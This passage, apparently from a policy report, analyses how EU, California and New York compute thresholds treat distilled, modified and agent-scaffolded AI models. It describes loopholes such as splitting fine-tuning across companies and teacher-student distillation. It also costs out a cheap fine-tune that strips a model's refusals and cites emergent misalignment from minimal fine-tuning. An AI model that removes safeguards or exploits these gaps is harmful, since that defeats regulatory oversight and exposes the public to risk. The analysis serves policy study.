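California's law has no rule on parent models or synthetic data, so whether a distilled model reaches the 10^26 threshold depends on what "the original training run" means in the text on Counsel Stack. For a student trained from fresh weights, the most natural reading is the student's own run of 9 × 10^23 operations, which is less than 1 percent of the threshold.

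The law also counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model". A regulator could argue that the teacher is such a model, which would bring the total to about 2 × 10^26 operations. But distillation does not modify the teacher. Its weights stay the same, and the developer can continue to sell it. The wording fits pruning and quantisation much better because they change an existing network. The teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations would still count towards a pruned or quantised version of it, which would remain a frontier model.

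The regulator has a slightly better argument for counting the computing power used to generate the teacher's text. The law lists what the total "shall include" but does not state that the list is complete, and the developer did use that computing power to train the student. But a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would have to write about 250 trillion tokens before generation alone reached 10^26 operations. In the example, where the developer keeps one token in twelve, generation reaches only about a tenth of the threshold.

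| Model made from the teacher | EU cumulative compute (FLOP) | Operations under California's most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30-billion-parameter student with new weights | 9 × 10^23 to 1.05 × 10^25 in the example | 9 × 10^23 |
| Pruned 30-billion-parameter model, trained further | About 2 × 10^26 | About 2 × 10^26 |
| Quantised copy of the whole teacher | About 2 × 10^26 | About 2 × 10^26 |

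New York's amended law leads to the same results because its scope is almost identical to California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation reports that Illinois's law and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also use California's definition, so they have the same gap.

### New York's distillation clause

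New York originally counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million, under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). An earlier version had no $5 million minimum. A commenter on Zvi's blog post *rtfb the raise act* explained that, without the minimum, the bill might have covered a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models if an intern then spent a few hundred dollars distilling a frontier model.

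The clause was narrower than it first appears. The New York State Senate text limited "knowledge distillation" to supervised learning in which a larger model or its output trains a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". That left out:

- a student as large as its teacher;
- a student that learns by reinforcement learning, with the teacher only scoring its answers;
- a student that is considerably weaker than its teacher;
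- a student of another student, since the first teacher had to meet the full test of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

The example student would not have been covered either. "Compute cost" included only the final training run, at average cloud prices. On the processor used in the earlier cost calculation, the student's 9 × 10^23 operations would take about 500,000 hours, or roughly $1 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Generating 20 trillion tokens would cost another $9 million, but this would not have counted because it was not part of the student's final training run. A 30-billion-parameter student would have needed about 25 trillion training tokens to exceed $5 million.

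Governor Hochul signed this text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York governors can negotiate such changes, called chapter amendments, in return for their signature. The March 2026 amending act, as given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole original article, including the distillation clause, and replaces it with a new one.

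### Why New York dropped it

The governor's stated reason, in her approval memo, was that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules and give companies clearer expectations. Neither reason is specific to distillation.

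The distillation clause probably disappeared because California's law never had one. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the governor opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of the California law and that legislators then bargained for additions. They obtained a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, among other things, but did not get the clause back.

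The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, had earlier warned legislators that duties on companies building "AI derived from frontier models" could reduce the supply of open models to start-ups. The warning does not show that this objection persuaded the governor.

Supporters of the clause saw its removal as a serious loss. Issie Lapowsky, who reported on the governor's draft for the news site Transformer, wrote that the clause was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained models by distillation. An anonymous source told her that the draft "just let China off the hook".

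The original text might not have achieved that aim. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, including distilled ones. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $6 million to train would have had no duties. The clause also covered a distilled model only if the model it was distilled from had used more than 10^26 operations in training. In Epoch AI's data, no model before Grok-3 had done so, so models distilled from older ones would probably have been outside the clause.

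### Should a student inherit its teacher's status?

Before the European Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos were concerned about two ways a developer could use distillation to get around a threshold. It could distil a model below the threshold into a better one that also stays below it. Or it could train an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model below it.

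Existing laws cover part of the second case. In California and New York, a company that trains such a teacher is already a frontier developer, and large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, as Cooley notes. In the EU, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Using a teacher to write most of a commercial student's training data might qualify, but the Commission's guidelines give no such example. The state laws leave a larger gap for the student itself. If the student is not a frontier model, its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report when releasing it, or report harm it causes as an incident involving a frontier model.

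Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student model whose teacher is above the compute threshold, however much compute the student's own training used. Alternatively, they suggest lowering the threshold for distilled models to match the compute that distillation saves, which they estimate at up to roughly a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would put the thresholds at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 operations in the United States.

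The factor of ten has a weak basis. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it partly from students that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers, assuming that a model one-tenth the size needs one-tenth the compute and can be just as capable. The compute assumption holds only if both models train on the same number of tokens. Experiments that compared models of equal performance found a 2.5-fold saving, which would put the lower thresholds at 4 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25.

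Even the tenfold allowance might not cover the example student. Its own training took 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the proposed EU threshold. It would exceed that threshold if the compute for the teacher's private writing also counted, even if none of the teacher's output was discarded. It would stay below the proposed American threshold even if only one in ten of the teacher's tokens was kept and the compute for generating all of them counted. The allowance would also need a rule for models that use only a little distilled data. Lowering a model's threshold tenfold would make little sense if only 1 percent of its training text came from a teacher.

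Regulating every student of a covered teacher avoids these calculations but also covers many harmless models. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to label e-mails, then trains a tiny network on those labels to sort e-mail. The sorter can't write computer viruses or explain how to make a weapon, yet it would be covered because its teacher is. The Center for Data Innovation calls the cost of such overly broad rules a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no comparable risk.

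It would also be hard to prove that one model was distilled from another. Ordinary text doesn't reliably show which model wrote it, and a developer can buy the text through an intermediary or rewrite it before training. A provider that logs its customers' requests might notice millions of systematic questions, but a regulator without those logs would have little evidence. If the teacher's weights are public, there may be no logs except any kept by the student's developer.

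Finally, people post chatbot answers online, so a new model may learn from several frontier models without its developer intending it. If 1 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set came from chatbots, it would contain 150 billion tokens of chatbot text. Under a rule that set no minimum amount of such text, almost every new language model could count as distilled from another model. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data for much the same reason.

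New York's original clause dealt with some of these objections by requiring both a minimum cost and capabilities similar to the teacher's. A regulator that revived it could count the cost of generating data as well as the final training run, and could set the minimum high enough to exempt small projects. It would still need a way to test whether the capabilities are similar. But if a regulator can show that a student has dangerous capabilities, it has a good reason to regulate the student even if it can't identify the teacher.

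## When does changing a model turn it into a different one?

Most modified models keep their predecessor's weights and adjust them through further training, whereas a distilled student starts with fresh weights. In the EU, a model that its original provider trains further remains the same model, however much it changes, but one that another company trains further may be a new model for which that company is responsible. Both rules come from the European Commission's guidelines because the AI Act does not address who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out.

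### When the original provider makes the change

Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the large pre-training run, before or after release. Stages of development do not count as separate models either. The five published snapshots of the small Apertus 1.5 model are therefore one model for EU purposes, a question Sun and colleagues' test left open. Apertus 1.5 is probably also the same model as the Apertus of 2025, since the team started from the old weights. Someone could argue, though, that training on another 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio was a second large pre-training run.

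The provider therefore keeps one set of documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assesses the risks continuously. Compute used for later upgrades is added to the compute used for pre-training. If pre-training took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and later upgrades take 4 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the model enters the systemic-risk class. The European Commission expects providers to monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle, even though the recital on cumulative compute mentions only work done before deployment.

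The AI Office's earlier *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a different rule. A provider's own changes could produce a distinct model if they used more than a third of the compute threshold for the model's class, which was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models. A provider that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to upgrade such a model would have needed separate documentation and a separate risk assessment for the result. The Commission dropped this rule when it adopted its broad reading of "model". The final version is easier to apply, but a provider can now change most of a model's behaviour without it counting as a new one.

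### When another company makes the change

The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission reasons that a change this large may give the model new properties that matter to regulators and to companies that build on it, which justifies new documentation. The modifier has probably also used a lot of new data, which justifies a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect that risk.

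The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. For ordinary training of all the weights, the number of parameters cancels out:

(6 × N × D_new) / (6 × N × D_original) = D_new / D_original

A modifier therefore becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission wants to treat models equally regardless of size, and the rule does so, but it favours modifiers of models that had a lot of training data. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's list of examples, a modifier could use 1.1 trillion tokens before becoming a provider. For the 600-million-parameter model, which had far more training data, the limit would be 12 trillion. LoRA adapters raise the limit to about half as many tokens as the original developer used, because the original weights stay frozen and training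 skips about 2 of the usual 6 operations per parameter and token.

Few modifications are this large. In its online summary, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". If another organisation had made Apertus 1.5 from the first Apertus, its continued pre-training would have used about 27 percent as many tokens as the original training for the small model, and 13 percent as many for the large one. Unless fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added enough compute to reach the threshold, the organisation would not have become a provider, even though it had trained a text model on images and audio.

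Reasoning models can be an exception. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have taken 40 percent of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. That would be two-thirds as much compute as the rest of the training used, so a company that did the same work on someone else's base model would have become the provider of a new model. When OpenAI does this work on its own base model, the lifecycle rule treats the result as the same model.

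A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it used. The European Commission sets no such limit on safety duties. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the duties for that class.

It can be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers upload data and fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. The Commission judges such cases individually and treats control over the weights as an important factor, so the developer may count as the modifier. The lifecycle rule would then apply, and the result would not be a new model.

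### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the threshold for the model's class, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The table compares the limits for an invented systemic-risk model, the large Apertus of 2025, and the 600-million-parameter model from the Commission's list.

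| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Limit if the modifier knows the figure | Limit if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented systemic-risk model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Model with 600 million parameters | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A company that uses 10^25 FLOP to modify the invented model becomes a provider only if it has no way to find out how much compute the original training used. Knowing the original compute makes a larger difference for Apertus. Because its developers published the details of its training, another company can train it on up to 5 trillion more tokens without becoming a provider. If they had kept those details secret and left no way to estimate the compute, the limit would be about 79 billion tokens.

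Not knowing therefore usually makes the rule stricter, which gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure or estimate it. Outsiders' estimates are often rough, and it is less clear how accurate they have to be. A cautious modifier could use the low end of the range. If outsiders put the invented model at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, give or take a factor of three, the lowest plausible limit would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, still four times the substitute limit.

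### How a model can pass 10^25 FLOP without a new provider

Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with another 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the company has added only 22 percent of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the one-third rule. The original model is still below the threshold, so nobody has the stricter duties. If the original provider had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

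This gap affects only original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to a smaller model's training compute leaves the total below 10^25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be in this range unless its later training has already taken it over the threshold.

Under the AI Office's draft guidelines, a company that modified a model would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original training and the modification together used more than 10^25 FLOP and the company could be expected to know how much compute the original training used. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks, since the original model was below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg, commenting on the draft, supported this condition because it stopped companies from avoiding the stricter duties by splitting development between them. The Commission left the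 condition out of the final guidelines.

The Commission could still intervene in such a case. The one-third figure is only an indicator, and a regulator could argue that taking a model past the AI Act's own threshold significantly changes its systemic risk. The Commission could also designate the model, but it would have to decide which company is the provider.

Companies that modify a model one after another can together add much more compute. For example, starting with a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three unrelated companies could in turn each add 33 percent to the training compute of the version it receives.

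| Company | Compute in the model it receives (FLOP) | Compute it adds (FLOP) | New total (FLOP) | Addition as a share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^24 | 1.65 × 10^24 | 6.65 × 10^24 | 33% |
| B | 6.65 × 10^24 | 2.19 × 10^24 | 8.84 × 10^24 | 44% |
| C | 8.84 × 10^24 | 2.92 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 | 58% |

The last model has 2.35 times the compute of the first and is above the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission does not explain what "original model" means in a chain, so it is unclear whether any of the companies became a provider. If the term means the model that each company received, none of them did. If it means the first model, B and C did. Even under the second reading, three companies could each add 33 percent of the first model's compute, almost doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider.

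Many companies can afford additions of this size. A's training would take about 900,000 hours on the processor used in the earlier cost calculations, or $1.8 million at $2 an hour. A chain like this could also form without anyone intending to avoid the law, because companies build on open models that others have already modified.

A single company could also split its work into several rounds of training, and the Commission does not specify whether those rounds count as one modification. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic review of the EU rules, finds that the way the rules treat fine-tuning along the value chain may create loopholes.

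### Modified models in California

California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It counts earlier training toward a model's compute total, so a frontier model is still a frontier model after any amount of further training. But a company has duties as a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute.

Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24. The result is a frontier model, but the company has used only 1 percent of the threshold. On a literal reading, the company is not a frontier developer and does not have to report safety incidents or publish a transparency report. The original developer has duties for its own model but isn't releasing the modified version.

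A regulator could argue that the earlier compute counts as the company's, because the definition of "frontier developer" refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that "the person has used" the computing power. But Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law applies to them, which suggests that the question isn't settled.

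In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review.

A frontier developer has to decide when a change makes its model a "substantially modified version", which needs a new transparency report. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, does not define the phrase, but it requires large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A developer could choose an amount of compute, a change in test results or some other criterion. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

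The regulated company therefore sets its own criterion, although the law forbids materially misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what criterion they use. Their reports don't have to summarise risk assessments either.

California's approach has one advantage over the EU's. It requires the same report for a new model and a substantially modified version, so a developer doesn't have to decide which one it is releasing.

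### A lower threshold for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a threshold of 15 percent, but for a different purpose. They wanted to determine when fine-tuning should count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations in the 2023 executive order, which did not address the question. They considered counting all fine-tuning impractical, since it is very common and typically takes less than 1 percent as much computation as pre-training. So they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model.

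They based their calculation on *Chinchilla*, a 2022 paper about how language models improve with scale. In their version of its result, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss varied randomly by about 1 percent, so Pistillo and Villalobos required a 2 percent improvement to be 95 percent certain that it was real. The compute must then grow by a factor of

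0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is a 14.4 percent increase, which they rounded up to 15. By the same formula, the EU's one-third rule allows a modifier to reduce loss by about 4 percent, and the chain of three companies would reduce it by about 12 percent. These figures are probably too high for fine-tuning, because the Chinchilla result describes models that grow along with their training data, and fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size.

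If the EU used a 15 percent threshold, the company that added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would become a provider. Pistillo and Villalobos would also count the total compute from all rounds of training, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting its training into small rounds. But they mention evidence that some fine-tuning well below their threshold has large effects. With a method called UL2R, developers can greatly improve a model's performance on some tasks using only 0.1 to 1 percent of its pre-training compute.

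### Measuring the change in behaviour

Compute is only an indirect measure of how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models directly. Their preferred method is to give both models the same tests, estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains, and add up the differences:

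d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a stands for the original's levels and b for the modified model's. If the original has levels of 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5, and the modified model has 3.0, 2.9, 4.0 and 4.1, then d is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. Successive changes in the same direction add up under this measure, so a regulator that compared the last model in a chain with the first could detect a large overall change even if each step was small.

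The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 90 percent of them. Two independent models of that accuracy would agree on about 65 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). So κ is about 0.71, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

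The two methods can give different results because a model may answer many questions differently while its overall abilities stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because these show broad changes and depend less on the choice of test questions.

The paper argues that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, so policymakers must choose a cut-off, ideally using data on how many models each option would affect. The cut-off has to be above zero, since even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently by chance. The paper includes no experiments and does not set a cut-off itself.

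Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest experiments to see whether measures that take less work can predict the change in behaviour. For example, researchers could quantise several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how much each model's capability profile changes, and use the results to set a limit on quantisation. Other techniques would need their own experiments. A compute threshold doesn't work for quantisation, because quantising a model can change its behaviour with almost no training. Pacchiardi and colleagues also note that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

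A behavioural test would be closer to the Commission's underlying standard of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk than the one-third rule is. But a company can estimate compute before training, whereas it could find out only afterwards whether the model's behaviour had changed enough to make the company a provider. The preferred test also measures only capabilities. If fine-tuning made a model stop refusing dangerous requests but left its abilities unchanged, d would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that propensities can change in this way, but they leave measuring them to future work.

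### Small but harmful fine-tuning

Suppose someone fine-tunes the large Apertus on 10 million tokens of answers that comply with harmful requests. This takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original training compute. On the processor from the earlier calculations, it would take two to three processor-hours and cost about $5.

A threshold low enough to include this case would also include almost all harmless fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos report that in late 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. No percentage can separate the harmful ones from the rest, because compute measures only the amount of training, not its content. Removing a model's refusals may take very little training, since the weights already contain the knowledge that the refusals keep from users.

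Fine-tuning can also cause unintended harm. Hacker and Holweg cite research on emergent misalignment, in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They therefore reject the assumption that a small modification is always insubstantial.

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third rule but also requiring a "consequence scan", in which the modifier considers what could go wrong because of the change. The modifier would become a provider if the modification used more compute than the threshold or the scan revealed a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally be an insubstantial modification, but fine-tuning on hate speech or changing the weights to remove refusals would be substantial, however little compute it took. They reserve the term "entirely new model" for models that have a substantially different architecture,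 behave very differently or were trained from scratch, and they generally count distilled student models as entirely new.

This test would include the most worrying cases, but modifiers would run the scan themselves and would benefit from finding no major risk. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to report it. The scan would be more useful for well-meaning companies that might otherwise not check for side effects. Hacker and Holweg also apply the test to changes that don't alter the weights, such as a system prompt that tells a model to produce hate speech. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, such a change affects the system but not the model.

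The EU's current rules partly cover small harmful modifications. Under the European Commission's general standard, a developer whose modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk could count as a provider, although the Commission's online summary gives only the one-third figure. The original provider also has to assess and reduce its model's risks, but only if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that this provider cannot foresee the effects of larger changes, which implies that it should take smaller ones into account, including attempts to remove safeguards. But the provider can do little about a harmful copy once the weights are public.

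Liability law could cover some of the remaining cases. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt, a company that substantially modifies a product and then markets it counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a manufacturer under the directive. If courts accepted this link but relied only on the one-third figure from the European Commission's guidelines, the person who spent $5 removing safeguards would not count as a manufacturer. Courts don't have to rely on that figure, because the Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability law. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Victims of other harms, such as defamation, would have to rely on national law.

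## Where does a model end and the agent built on it begin?

Unlike fine-tuning, building an agent usually leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer instead writes software around the model, called a scaffold. A scaffold can greatly change what the model achieves and how safely it behaves, but it doesn't add to the training compute on which the EU, California and New York base their thresholds.

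### What a scaffold adds

A language model on its own turns an input text into an output text. A scaffold calls the model again and again until a task is finished, usually in this way:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.
2. The model outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool.
3. If the output is a request, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text.
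4. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no more requests.

Many scaffolds also have a memory, such as a folder of notes that the agent can reopen when the text is too long for the model's input. Some start sub-agents, each with its own conversation and part of the task.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe a program they wrote for running groups of agents. An experimenter defines each agent in a configuration file by choosing its model, its role, its tools, its first tasks and the other agents it can contact. Only the choice of model refers to trained parameters. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, everything else in the file belongs to the AI system.

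### More computation from the same weights

A scaffold increases inference compute, the operations a model uses when it runs. A dense model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10^13. If an agent calls the same model 200 times and each call produces 1,000 tokens, the task takes 2.8 × 10^16 operations, or 400 times as many, not counting those used to reread earlier text. The agent would still have to complete about 225 million such tasks to match the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the large Apertus model.

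The extra operations help for several reasons. When a model writes out intermediate steps, those steps become input for the tokens that follow, so more computation goes into the final answer. An agent that runs its own code receives the error messages and can correct the code. As with ensembles, repeated attempts help if a program can check the results. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts.

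Pistillo and Villalobos collect measurements of how much extra inference compute improves a model's results. In one experiment on mathematics problems, sampling ten times as many answers from a model and keeping the best improved results as much as using five times the training compute would have. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute was comparable to more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

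*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) adds two examples from OpenAI's early reasoning models. The o1 model scored higher on a school mathematics competition as it used more inference compute. A later model, o3, used 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini without reaching a plateau. The o3 comparison is weaker evidence because the two models have different weights, so some of the improvement must come from training. All these measurements date from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in current models.

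### Can inference compute replace training compute?

Ord argues that inference scaling, which means using more compute when a model runs, could make it unworkable to regulate models by training compute. A threshold works if training compute separates the few potentially dangerous models from the rest, but a model below the threshold may perform like one above it if given enough compute at run time. Ord wrote when press reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, but the argument doesn't depend on this, since extra inference compute can improve a model's results whether or not pre-training improves too.

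As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that multiplying inference compute by ten is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (inference multiple)^0.7

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, using 27 times the usual inference compute would be equivalent to reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and using about 720 times would be equivalent to reaching the American threshold of 10^26.

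Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100, and that most capabilities stop improving beyond that point. They estimate that performance in mathematics and coding keeps improving for longer, with 100,000 to a million times more inference compute reducing the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The table applies both estimates to the model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

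| Inference compute per request | Equivalent training compute, Ord's rule (FLOP) | Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the usual amount | 1.3 × 10^26 | About 10^26 | Somewhat over 10^26 |
| 10,000 times | 6.3 × 10^26 | About 10^26 | No separate estimate |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.6 × 10^28 | About 10^26 | About 10^28 |

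The two estimates in the top row agree closely, but both rely on the same 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The lower rows differ because Ord's formula has no plateau. Ord warned against relying too heavily on the formula and named plateaus as the main limit on inference scaling. A model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times its usual compute might be unable to use most of it. But Ord also expected plateaus to rise quickly as developers found better methods, and a better scaffold is one way to raise them.

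Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that heavy inference makes each request more expensive, so developers may find it a poor way to avoid a threshold. If an ordinary answer costs 1 cent, an answer that uses 1,000 times the compute costs $10. On the processor used in the earlier cost calculations, at $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24 costs about $110 million more, enough to buy 11 million of the $10 answers. A chatbot company with millions of users would spend that much within days, but a criminal group that needs a few hundred very good answers would spend only a few thousand dollars. Cost therefore limits how widely such a system can be used much more than it limits the harm from a single use.

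Ord similarly argues that if each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same computers can run only 1 percent as many tasks at once. A developer that reaches a new level of capability by using more inference compute therefore can't immediately deploy millions of copies, which gives governments and safety researchers some time to react.

### Could a threshold include inference compute?

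Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting above-normal inference compute toward a model's total compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP for inference. If its developer raises this to 10^15 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

The rule would need a better baseline. The 10^11 FLOP that Pistillo and Villalobos describe as compute per request is close to the compute needed for a single token. At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 90 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens would use 900 times the baseline, so a literal reading would put nearly every chatbot of that size over the threshold. A regulator would first have to define a normal answer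 length, which varies with the task.

Ord identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that training thresholds classify models, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody used the model. The same weights could be below the limit for a user who asks a short question and above it for one who selects the highest reasoning setting. The provider of an open-weight model would not know which users had taken it over the limit.

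As one alternative, Ord considers a lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. A regulator could apply it before release. But so many current models have a reasoning mode that the lower threshold would soon become the main one. It would cover the large Apertus 1.5, for instance, since the original pre-training alone took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the new version can reason at length.

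A more modest reply to Ord is that a training threshold only needs to work as a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, and rely on capability tests and monitoring after release for the rest of their oversight. *Beyond Training*, the September 2026 paper on governing AI at the point of use, accepts training thresholds as a first filter but rejects them as a complete system of regulation. The reply is sound as long as the filter catches most of the dangerous models, but it becomes weaker as small models can do more with good scaffolds.

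### What the law requires of an agent's builder

Under the EU's AI Act, an agent is an AI system. Writing a scaffold takes no training compute, so it cannot push a model over 10^25 FLOP or make the builder a provider under the one-third rule. California's broad definition of a model might include the scaffold, but including it would not affect whether the model meets the state's threshold.

Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. Company B builds an agent on it that uses 1,000 times as much inference compute per task as an ordinary chat. By Ord's rule, the agent may perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the systemic-risk threshold. Neither company has the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. The European Commission could designate A's model as a systemic risk, but the duties would then fall on A, which may know nothing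 about B's agent. B may have duties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but those duties depend on what the agent is for, such as screening job applicants, and the EU has postponed them.

If A's model were above the threshold, A would have to evaluate it and reduce its risks, including risks from agents that A can foresee. B would still not be a model provider, so in practice A would have the duty to test even though B would be the one who knew what needed testing.

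*Beyond Training* compares three sets of rules based on training compute: the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory plans for frontier AI. It finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The comparison leaves out California and New York, whose definitions also count only training compute. Some duties under these laws do concern models in use, such as the duty to report serious incidents, but none of the laws brings a model or an agent into a regulated class because of heavy use of inference compute.

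*Beyond Training* mainly classifies 20 ways to govern inference. Some monitor how people use models, others verify facts such as which model a company is running, and others enforce limits. The paper rates each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, though this does not mean the technology is good enough for a regulator to rely on. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five, and rated the other two slightly more cautiously.

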